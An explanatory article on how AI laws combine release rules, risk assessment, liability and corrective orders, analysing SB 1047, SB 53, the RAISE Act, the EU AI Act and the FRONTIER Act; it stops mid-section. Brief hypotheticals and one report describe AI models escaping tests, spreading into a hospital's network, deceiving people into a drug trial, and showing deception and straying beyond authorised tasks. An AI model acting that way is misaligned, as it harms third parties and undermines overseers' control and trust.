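# How laws on advanced AI combine release rules, risk assessment, compensation and corrective orders

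## What are the four kinds of legal control?

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence deal mostly with general-purpose models, which learn from very large collections of text, images and other data and can then translate, write software or carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. American statutes call the most capable of these "frontier models", and only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). Several US states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for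 Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the start of New York's RAISE Act.

These laws, and the bills that failed along the way, use some mix of four instruments.

A release rule governs whether, when and on what conditions a developer may make a model available to others. Similarly, a drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has examined the trials and approved it. Release rules for AI can be much weaker. A law may leave the decision to the developer and forbid release only where the danger is unreasonable, or it may only require the developer to file some paperwork first.

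A risk assessment duty requires the developer to look for dangers, record what it finds and report it. Like a lift inspection, the assessment does not by itself take the system out of use, but it makes it hard for the developer to claim ignorance of the dangers found. This kind of control also includes incident reporting, the duty to tell an authority about specified dangerous events within a set time.

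Liability determines who pays for harm. If a careless driver knocks down a cyclist, a court can award the cyclist damages for hospital bills and lost wages. The cyclist normally has to prove negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, but under strict liability no such proof is needed. A fine goes to the state rather than to the injured person. Legislators mostly use fines to enforce the other duties.

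A corrective order is a binding instruction from a court or regulator to stop, change, withdraw or repair something. For example, a regulator can order a carmaker to recall cars with faulty airbags. If a court issues the order, lawyers call it an injunction.

Lawyers also sort controls by whether they act before harm (*ex ante*) or after it (*ex post*). Release rules and most risk assessment act before harm, although incident reporting starts only once something has gone wrong. Liability acts after harm, because without an injury there is usually nothing to claim. But a developer that expects to pay for injuries may take more care in advance, which is part of the economic case for using both kinds of control together. Corrective orders can come before or after harm. A judge may halt a dangerous activity before it hurts anyone, while a recall tends to follow the first failures and prevent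 the next ones.

### One model, from training to withdrawal

Suppose a Californian developer with annual revenue of $2 billion sets out to train a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. The developer plans to sell the model in Europe, New York and California.

Some duties begin during training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines explains that, under the EU's rules, a developer must notify the Commission once a model passes 10²⁵ operations or it becomes known that it will, and within two weeks at the latest. That can be well before training ends. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This is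 the closest thing in the New York law to a release rule, but it is a weak one because the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact people, none of which bears on whether the model is safe.

A developer's own engineers may use a model for coding or research months before any customer sees it, and a law that covered only release would miss this internal use. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state summaries, by default every three months. In the EU, the Commission interprets "placing on the market" to include using a model in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. Its guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative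 interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Liability does not depend on release either, so if an unreleased model breaks out of a test and damages a stranger's computers, the stranger may have a claim.

Most of the laws' duties apply at release, so it matters what counts as release. Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to an outside laboratory mainly for evaluation does not count. The Commission counts a model as released when it first becomes available on the Union market, whether through a download, a cloud service, an app or an API (a connection that lets other companies' software use the model).

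Now a security firm fine-tunes the model, training it further on extra data, so that it can search customers' networks for weaknesses. In the Commission's view, the firm has made a new model, and has a developer's duties of its own, only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, which here means more than 10²⁶ operations. Hardly any security firm could afford that, and the Commission says it expects most modifications to fall below the threshold. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes a fixed threshold for firms that cannot know or estimate the original figure. For a model in the EU's top tier it is a third of 10²⁵ operations, so in this example a firm that does not know the figure faces a threshold thirty times lower than one that does. Even above the threshold, the firm is responsible only for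 its modification. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the original developer's later fine-tuning always counts as work on the same model, so the developer cannot use this test to claim it has made a new one.

A bank licenses the adapted model and puts it to use, which makes the bank the deployer. The employee who types in the instructions is the user. The system then gets from the bank's network into a hospital's and shuts down the hospital's records. The hospital, which never bought, used or agreed to anything, is an injured third party. It can sue, and a court must then decide how much the developer, the security firm and the bank each owe. An insurer may pay part of that amount. Well before any harm occurs, insurers may also refuse cover or charge more if a customer's precautions look poor.

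A regulator may want the model changed or removed. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can require corrective measures and, in serious cases, request that a provider (the Act's word for a developer that puts a model on the market) restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The imaginary developer could be fined up to about $60 million. Withdrawal works well enough while the model runs on the developer's own servers. But if the developer has published open weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, anyone may have a copy and no order can bring the copies back. The law's requirements before release therefore matter much more for such a model. Withdrawal also does not change the hospital's claim.

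### Which models the laws cover

These controls apply only when a model or its developer falls within a law's scope. Legislators have mainly defined that scope by the amount of computation used in training, sometimes adding a financial test.

| Law and category | Training computation (operations) | Annual revenue | Spending on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose model | over 10²³ (indicative) | no test | no test |
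| EU AI Act: model with systemic risk | over 10²⁵ (presumption) | no test | no test |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act: frontier developer | over 10²⁶ | no test | no test |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act: large frontier developer | over 10²⁶ | over $500 million | no test |

The EU calls its top tier "systemic risk", and developers of models in that tier must evaluate them and report incidents. A developer that used 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model would have those duties for it in Europe, but none under the Californian or New York law.

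The spending column is empty because New York dropped its spending test. The original RAISE Act applied to models that had passed 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computation, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also covered distilled models, smaller ones that learn from a larger model's output, above $5 million, according to JD Supra. The 2026 rewrite adopted California's revenue test instead. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, it also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The rewrite removed the explicit coverage of distilled models, so a small model with much of a frontier model's ability now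 seems to be exempt unless its own training passes 10²⁶ operations.

A start-up that trains a frontier model on investors' money and has few sales still has some duties in both states, such as reporting serious incidents. But because of the revenue test, it falls outside the penalty clauses in both statutes, which apply only to large developers.

Laws use training computation as a stand-in for danger partly because it is practical to apply. SB 53 tells California's Department of Technology, when it recommends new definitions each year, to consider whether developers can work out before training if the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the result. Computation does fairly well on all three, while a direct measure of dangerousness would not. But computation is only an indirect measure, and thresholds based on it become outdated. In April, *AI model providers'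 outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, current to 27 July 2026, still gives the threshold as 10²⁵ operations.

The EU allows exceptions to its threshold. A developer above it may argue that its model lacks the capabilities that the law presumes, and the Commission may designate a model below it. The Act also regulates some AI systems according to their use, whatever their size, including systems for recruitment, education and law enforcement. However, Mayer Brown reports that an amending regulation has delayed those duties until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products such as medical devices.

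### SB 1047, one bill with all four

Both American laws derive from SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that the California Legislature passed in August 2024 but that never became law. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computation to train, along with some expensive fine-tuned versions. It addressed "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

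The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) included all four kinds of legal control. Its release rule prohibited a developer from making a model publicly or commercially available "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The rule also prohibited internal use in such cases for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. The bill's risk assessment rules required the developer to put in place a "written and separate safety and security protocol" before training began, test the model before use or release, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

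The state's Attorney General could sue for "monetary damages" and punitive damages. The bill also set civil penalties "not exceeding 10 percent of the cost" of the training computation for a first violation that did harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a newly trained model that only just met the bill's cost test, those limits come to about $10 million and $30 million. The damages clause did not let victims themselves sue under the bill, but it did not affect their rights under other laws.

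For corrective orders, the Attorney General could ask a court for "injunctive or declaratory relief", and the developer had to build in advance "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". Without that capability, an order to switch a model off would achieve little. But the definition of a full shutdown covered only training and the copies under the developer's control, so it would not have stopped copies of open weights that others had already downloaded.

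The parts were also connected. A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care was to consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. These considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", so a good protocol would have helped a developer in court but not guaranteed a win.

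Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he objected that the bill selected models by size and ignored how people would deploy them, so it would cover a large model in a harmless setting but not a small one in a dangerous setting. This is a fair criticism of the coverage test, but it has less to do with the four instruments. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the 10²⁶ threshold and dropped most of the instruments.

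Risk assessment survived in SB 53 as a duty on large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law does not ban unreasonably dangerous releases, provide for damages or require a shutdown capability. Courts can issue injunctions under it only to protect whistleblowers. The only sanction for a developer that breaks the safety rules is a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a tenth of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation involving the cheapest newly trained model it covered.

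People disagree about whether this was a retreat. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the state had traded away safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied it. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* points instead to a state report on frontier AI, which emphasized transparency and reporting and perhaps encouraged Wiener to do the same. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends the result, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right place to start when the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. SB 53 leaves existing remedies intact, so the hospital in the example could still bring an ordinary negligence claim in California.

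## When does prevention work better than payment afterwards?

A law as light as SB 53 might be all a state needed if the threat of negligence claims like the hospital's were enough to keep developers careful. In the early 1980s, Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out when the threat of paying damages makes people careful enough and when it is better for the state to tell them in advance what to do.

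*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983; published in a law journal in 1984) names four factors that bear on the choice between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), contains the mathematics.

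Liability works well when the person creating a risk understands it better than any official could. Someone cutting down a tree in the back garden can see whether it might hit the neighbour's garage, but a government agency can't. A frontier developer also knows more than outsiders about how it trained its model and what its tests found, but how much it knows depends partly on how thoroughly it investigates. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the prospect of lawsuits will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, because plaintiffs could use worrying test results as evidence. Shavell leaves this effect out because he treats each side's knowledge as fixed. The effect is a fairly strong argument for a duty to assess risks, even if the law otherwise relies mostly on liability.

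The injurer's wealth matters because injurers cannot pay more than they have. Shavell's examples include hotel fires and dam collapses, which can easily cost more than the owner is worth. The worst accidents feared from AI would be larger still, and some frontier developers are young companies.

An injurer may also escape a lawsuit. A patient with lung cancer may never find out whether the cause was a workplace, medical X-rays or neither. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Other harms, such as election interference, are hard to express as an injury that a court can value. Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* similarly argues that AI harms tend to be systemic and hard to trace to a cause. Some types of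 harm are much easier to detect and trace, though. If a model breaks out of a test and damages a company's servers, the company will probably notice, and may well work out where the attack came from.

Liability can cost less to run than regulation because a court acts only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to check on everybody. Shavell later treated this as a built-in advantage of negligence in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. The advantage is large for car accidents because there are so many drivers. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so supervising them need not cost much compared with the harm at stake, and a lawsuit about how one of them trained a model would be long and technical. Cost therefore probably matters less for frontier AI than the other three factors do.

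### A $100 billion accident

Suppose a developer's model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The developer can cut that chance to 0.2 per cent by spending $0.5 billion on extra testing and security. Expected harm (the probability multiplied by the size of the loss) then falls from $1 billion to $0.2 billion. Society avoids $0.8 billion of expected harm at a cost of $0.5 billion, so the developer ought to spend the money.

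But suppose the developer has only $10 billion in assets. If the accident happens, it loses $10 billion and goes bankrupt, and the victims bear the other $90 billion. Spending $0.5 billion would therefore reduce its expected damages by only $0.08 billion, from $0.1 billion to $0.02 billion. A developer that cared only about money would not do it.

In Shavell's model, an injurer spends *x* on care, and an accident then has probability *p*(*x*) and causes harm *h*. The best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. The injurer instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is the injurer's assets. The two expressions match only if a lawsuit is certain and the injurer can pay in full.

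In the example, if victims always sue, care becomes worthwhile for the developer only once it has $62.5 billion to lose. If they sue less than 62.5 per cent of the time, no amount of wealth is enough, because even a developer that could pay the whole $100 billion would expect to save less than the precautions cost.

These figures assume strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a developer that has taken reasonable care pays nothing, so the $10 billion developer would save $0.1 billion rather than $0.08 billion, but that is still only a fifth of the cost.

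### A regulator that cannot tell developers apart

A regulator could order the developer to take the precautions, and the order would work however little money the developer had, but it would be difficult for the regulator to know which developers to order.

A second developer might have an identical model except that its worst accident would cost $10 billion. The same precautions would then save only $0.08 billion in expected harm, far less than their $0.5 billion cost. A regulator that cannot tell the two developers apart has to treat them alike. If it requires the precautions from both, it wastes $0.42 billion on the safer model. If it exempts both, it gives up a net gain of $0.3 billion on the more dangerous one. Exempting both loses less, so a regulator that calculates correctly would exempt even the more dangerous model.

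Adding liability to regulation can help. If the developer of the dangerous model has $100 billion and victims are sure to sue, it will take the precautions without an order, while the developer of the safer model will rightly decide not to. The regulator can then require only precautions that are worthwhile even for the safer model. This is roughly why Shavell favours a modest standard combined with liability. The standard makes every firm take some care, including firms that lawsuits would barely affect, and liability leads the riskier firms to do more. Without liability, the regulator would have to set a higher standard, which would make the safer firms spend more on precautions that aren't worthwhile for them.

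Shavell illustrated this with much smaller sums. In his example, each firm might cause an accident costing between $10,000 and $100,000, with every amount in that range equally common. If there is regulation but no liability, the regulator should require every firm to spend $86.12 on care. That is the right amount for a firm that would cause $55,000 of harm, but too much for firms that would cause less and too little for firms that would cause more. If firms can also be held liable, the best requirement depends on their assets and the chance of a lawsuit.

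| Each firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better instrument on its own | Best required spending alongside liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | regulation | $86.12 |

In the top row, the rule affects only firms that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because the others already spend more than $70 for fear of being sued. In the bottom row, liability would not lead any firm to spend as much as $86.12, so it adds nothing to what the regulator requires.

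Shavell proves that combining regulation with liability is best only when the threat of damages is weakened but still strong enough to matter. If the injurer has very little to lose compared with the harm, or will very probably escape suit, regulation alone does just as well. A developer with $10 billion facing a $100 billion accident is in roughly that position. There may still be good reason to let the victims sue, since $10 billion in compensation is better than nothing, but Shavell's calculation doesn't include that benefit because it adds up the costs of care and harm regardless of who bears them.

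He also considered what happens if the regulator knows something about the danger that firms do not. In the case from the top row, if firms underestimate the harm by $10,000, the best requirement rises from $70 to $81. If they overestimate it by the same amount, no requirement is necessary, because they already take more than enough care. The case for a requirement on AI developers therefore depends heavily on whether they tend to underestimate the harm.

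### When nobody knows what a court will require

In Shavell's model, the injurer knows that it must pay for any harm it causes if the victim sues. Under negligence, a developer also has to guess how much care a court will consider reasonable. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) showed that this uncertainty can distort behaviour even if the injurer is rich and the victim always sues.

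Consider again the $100 billion accident, with a developer that can pay for all of it. If courts would clearly treat the $0.5 billion of precautions as reasonable care, taking them cuts the developer's expected damages from $1 billion to nothing, so it takes them. But if courts are so unpredictable that the developer expects to lose 50 per cent of cases without the precautions and 40 per cent with them, the precautions cut expected damages only from $0.5 billion to $0.08 billion. That saving of $0.42 billion is less than the precautions cost, so the developer decides against them even though society needs them.

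A small amount of uncertainty can have the opposite effect. Suppose the developer has taken the precautions but thinks they are so close to the legal standard that it has a 50 per cent chance of losing in court. It would then spend another $0.05 billion on measures that would impress a court without improving safety, because they would reduce that chance to 10 per cent and save $0.08 billion in expected damages.

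The 1987 working paper by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen gives genetic engineering as an example of a technology whose legal standard was very uncertain, and car accidents as an example where there was little uncertainty. Frontier AI in 2026 looks more like genetic engineering did then. American courts have begun to hear the first lawsuits over these models, as Ramakrishnan describes, and the legislation that has followed mostly concerns harms such as suicides that chatbots allegedly induced. A developer will not learn much from those cases about how carefully it should guard against a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

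Regulation can help by setting a minimum level of care. If courts never accept less than the regulator requires, developers can rule out the most lenient rulings, and they take more care. Kolstad and colleagues found that the minimum should normally be below the ideal level of care, because the remaining uncertainty leads developers to do somewhat more than the minimum. Shavell reached a similar conclusion by considering bankruptcy and harms that never lead to lawsuits. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on Kolstad and colleagues' article, found that its argument needs one further, mild assumption. A larger qualification, from the article itself, is that where uncertainty already makes firms too careful, adding a safety rule makes them even more so.

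Another argument for using both liability and regulation applies when money cannot fully compensate the victim. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* considers deaths and serious injuries where potential victims can affect their own exposure to the danger. It finds that negligence liability alone works badly in these cases and that the best policy may combine it with regulation. Many of the harms that frontier AI laws address are deaths, but bystanders to an AI-assisted attack usually have little control over their exposure, so the result does not apply directly to them.

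### Forbidding an act and putting a price on it

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed asked how the law should protect a right once it has decided who holds it. If a factory's smoke bothers a neighbour who has a right to clean air, a court applying what they called a property rule could order the factory to stop unless it buys the neighbour's consent at a price the neighbour accepts. Under a liability rule, the factory can carry on without consent if it pays what a court thinks the damage is worth. They called some rights inalienable, meaning that the law does not permit their sale at any price. For example, people cannot sell themselves into slavery.

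Property rules work best when a few people can bargain easily. If the smoke reaches thousands of homes, the factory would need thousands of agreements, and any one neighbour could refuse to sign without a huge payment. It may then be better to let a court decide how much the factory must pay. Drivers can't negotiate in advance with every pedestrian either, which is one reason the law lets people drive and makes them pay for the accidents they cause.

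Like drivers, AI developers cannot get permission from everyone they might hurt, which favours letting them act and pay damages afterwards. But damages work only if a court can value the harm and collect the money. A developer with $10 billion that causes $100 billion of harm can pay at most a tenth of the damages, so there is a case for forbidding the act instead. SB 1047 would have done this by banning unreasonably risky releases. The ban was closer to an inalienability rule than to a property rule, because no victim could have sold a developer permission to break it. A law can forbid only the most dangerous releases and leave smaller harms to ordinary damages.

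### Should liability or regulation come first for AI?

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) argues for relying mainly on tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. Developers impose risks on other people without paying for them, and the textbook remedy is to make whoever creates a risk bear its cost. A tax can do that for carbon emissions, since the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide is fairly easy to estimate, but nobody knows how to calculate the right tax on training a model. Liability does not require that calculation in advance. Weil also doubts that an agency could write good rules for a technology it understands less well than the developers do. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, adds that courts decide after the harm, when they know more, whereas prior rules impose costs up front and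 depend on early agreement about the risks.

This is Shavell's argument from knowledge. It is good but limited, because the better information comes only from harm that somebody has already suffered. That is tolerable for a $10 million accident, but much less so for a $100 billion one.

Weil recognises that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer. He proposes charging the developer for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals the danger. In his example, an AI system deceives people into joining a risky drug trial, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $2 billion. Divided among the 100 participants, this gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation. A developer with $10 billion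 could pay this, so the scheme avoids the problem of limited assets in Shavell's analysis.

Weil's proposal depends, as he says, on small accidents happening first. If only one dangerous system in five caused a small accident first, a developer would expect to pay $0.4 billion for creating a $2 billion risk, unless courts made each award five times larger. The award would then be $10 billion, which would take everything the developer had. American courts also normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and they dislike awards that are a high multiple of the compensation (here, 200 times). Weil thinks courts or legislatures should change these doctrines, and that legislatures should also require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

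Van der Merwe and colleagues take the opposing view that regulation should come first, with liability as a stopgap until regulation exists and a useful supplement afterwards. Besides bankruptcy and causation, they point to the problem of overconfidence. The company most eager to release a model may be the one that most underestimates its danger, and the threat of damages does little to restrain a company that doesn't expect to pay any. In the example, a developer with $100 billion that believes its model is ten times safer than it is expects to save only $0.08 billion by taking precautions, so it behaves exactly like the developer with $10 billion. A rule that applies to every developer avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what each one believes.

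This argument fits Shavell's extended analysis, provided the regulator judges the danger better than the overconfident company does. The regulator need not be better informed than the whole industry. If most developers already take a precaution, the regulator needs little knowledge of its own to require it of the rest. It is harder to see how a regulator could specify precautions that nobody has invented yet, and on this point Weil's argument is stronger. Under strict liability, a developer gains by finding new ways to prevent harm, whereas a rule can only require known ones. But each developer gains only from the accidents it avoids itself, not from competitors' use of its discoveries. Another commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, which also favours putting liability at the centre, concedes that for this reason liability alone will not produce enough safety research.

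Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, argues that expert disagreement about the risks is likely to make rules set in advance either too lax or too strict. Approval systems have a similar problem, because officials must still decide how safe is safe enough. But a judge or jury setting damages for a catastrophe that nearly happened has to estimate the same risk. They have more evidence because they do it later, but this helps only if a court can still hear the case by then.

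### Could too many controls stop useful work?

Some people worry more about the combined burden of these legal instruments than about which comes first. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas to whom Weil was responding in 2025, supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation partly because he feared that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. The R Street Institute's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* objects to relying on courts as they are, though it accepts that the approach would be hard to oppose if courts were expert and efficient and people brought only well-founded claims. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer that recommends no particular policy, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) warn that excessive content restrictions, burdensome compliance duties or unclear liability could make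 language models much less useful.

In Shavell's analysis, a firm subject to both a safety rule and liability takes whichever level of care is higher, the one the regulator requires or the one that the threat of damages makes worthwhile. If combining these controls does harm, the cause must be something he left out, such as duplicated paperwork or court errors. The findings of Kolstad and colleagues support the worry about combining controls in one situation, when developers are already taking too much care because they fear falling just short of the legal standard.

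Shavell also assumed that every firm continues its activity and chooses only how much care to take, but a developer can decide not to release a model. Suppose that, before safety and accident costs, a model would earn its developer $0.6 billion and be worth $3 billion to society as a whole. The precautions cost $0.5 billion and leave $0.2 billion of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer faces $0.7 billion in costs, more than its profit, so it cancels a model that would have left society $2.3 billion better off. Under negligence, it pays only the $0.5 billion for precautions if it takes them and the court agrees that they were reasonable, so it releases the model.

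Ramakrishnan defends a negligence rule partly because it takes more account of the benefits that developers create for other people. Weil replies that governments should reward those benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, and that excusing developers from paying for harm is a poorly aimed subsidy. He is right in principle, since the $2.3 billion case does not arise if the developer receives a suitable subsidy. But governments would have to work out which models deserve one, and that takes much the same knowledge that Weil doubts regulators have.

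*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) is more favourable to prior rules. When courts make errors, firms may abandon activities that are worth more to society than to themselves. Regulation can encourage those activities if following the rules reduces the risk of paying damages. On this view, a clear safety rule may lead to more AI development, but only if courts count compliance in the developer's favour. However, a developer that is safe from lawsuits once it meets the rule has less reason to take precautions beyond it.

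In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) find that a tax equal to the expected harm falls short of the best outcome because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what they believe. They propose that the regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a limited trial, rather than choose between a tax and a fixed standard at the outset. The regulator would then use the trial's results to release the system or withdraw it. If a limited trial can reveal the danger, it provides the knowledge that Shavell's regulator lacks. For open-weight models, the trial has to take place before the weights are published.

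## When may an advanced AI system be released?

In the United States and the European Union, the developer decides when to release a frontier model, and the law mostly governs what the developer must check or publish first. No law in force in either place requires a limited trial before release, as is standard for medicines. China requires clearance before a public launch. American legislators spent much of 2026 arguing over whether the federal government should be able to stop a release.

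Possible release rules differ mainly in who decides and who has the burden of proof. If a regulator has to approve each release, a model stays off the market until it is approved, but if the regulator only has the power to block releases, the developer can release the model unless the regulator steps in.

| Design | Examples and status | Who decides | Who has to prove the case | How a developer can object |
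|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | China's filing rules (in force); some EU high-risk systems (from 2028) | regulator or licensed assessor | developer | appeal against an EU assessor's refusal |
| Self-certification | most other EU high-risk systems (from December 2027) | developer | developer, to itself | no need, unless a regulator steps in later |
| Notice and waiting period | US merger control (in force); no frontier AI law | developer, unless the regulator objects in time | regulator | in court |
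| Ban on unreasonable releases | SB 1047 (vetoed); original RAISE bill (rewritten) | developer first, a court later | the state | in court |
| Power to block | FRONTIER Act (bill); Senate draft (no text published) | federal government | government, under the FRONTIER Act | hearing, then federal court |
| Outright ban | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | legislature | the state, on whether the ban covers the system | in court |

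### Asking permission first

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses three American agencies as templates for approving AI models. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and then separately approves its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from laboratory research through clinical trials to monitoring after sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. An AI regulator could likewise require permission before a developer trains a model, publishes its weights or sells access to it. At each stage the developer would have to show that the model was safe enough, so an inconclusive test would keep the model off the market.

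That is a strong advantage for open weights, because a mistaken release is permanent. It is weaker for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, because the developer can correct some mistakes later and months of delay might deprive users of substantial benefits.

The EU's AI Act requires a check called a conformity assessment, but only for uses it treats as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists robot-assisted surgery, exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples. Where AI is part of a product that already needs outside certification, as many medical devices do, an independent body examines the manufacturer's evidence and can refuse a certificate, though the manufacturer can appeal. The 2026 amending regulation, known as the omnibus, postponed the duties for these products by a year.

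A developer can put a general-purpose model on the EU market without a certificate or anyone's approval, however capable the model is. But a company that builds the model into a surgical robot will need a certificate for the robot.

China's rules come closer to approving the models themselves. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing from providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this includes chatbots open to the public. The provider assesses its own service and submits the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Although this is formally a filing, providers wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch, so it works much like a licence. The Measures contain no appeal procedure of their own. Much of the assessment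 concerns forbidden content, including political content, so a chatbot may pass without being rigorously tested for whether it would help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### Letting the developer decide

For most high-risk uses that are not part of a regulated product, such as CV sorting, the EU lets the provider do the conformity assessment itself and sell the system without outside approval. The provider compiles the technical documents, checks them against the Act's requirements and signs a declaration that the system complies. A national authority can ask for the documents later, and a false declaration exposes the provider to penalties. The omnibus postponed these duties by sixteen months.

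The main American bill on frontier models also relies on self-certification, but with more outside checking. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). In September it was still before a House committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). Bills that have not passed lapse when the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

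The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places more duties on larger developers. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it uses test results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. The federal government would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, and an outside auditor would check every year whether the developer had followed its own framework.

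A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire a verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. Auditors check only whether a developer kept its promises, but verifiers would judge whether those promises were good enough. They would report at least every six months, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that they would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce to a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer would not have to wait for a verifier's report before releasing a model, so the first criticism of its precautions could come months after the release.

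The verifiers' standard could also let a developer skip precautions that are worth their cost. Verifiers would ask whether precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose again that a model is worth $3 billion to society and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the model passes, even if the developer has refused to spend $0.5 billion on precautions that would prevent $0.8 billion of expected harm. A court applying a negligence standard would consider those precautions. The bill's definition leaves this gap open, though the government's minimum requirements could close it.

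Without a release rule, developers decide by their own standards whether to release a model. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

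OpenAI set the standards, ran the tests and judged the results. The episode is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a planned launch for safety reasons, but weak evidence of what a rival with lower standards would have done with the same results. SB 53 can make a company's policy legally binding, because a large developer has to follow the framework it publishes. But developers write those frameworks and can change them. Even under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could change its framework and wait up to 30 days to publish its reasons, as long as the new version met the federal minimum.

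### Giving notice and waiting

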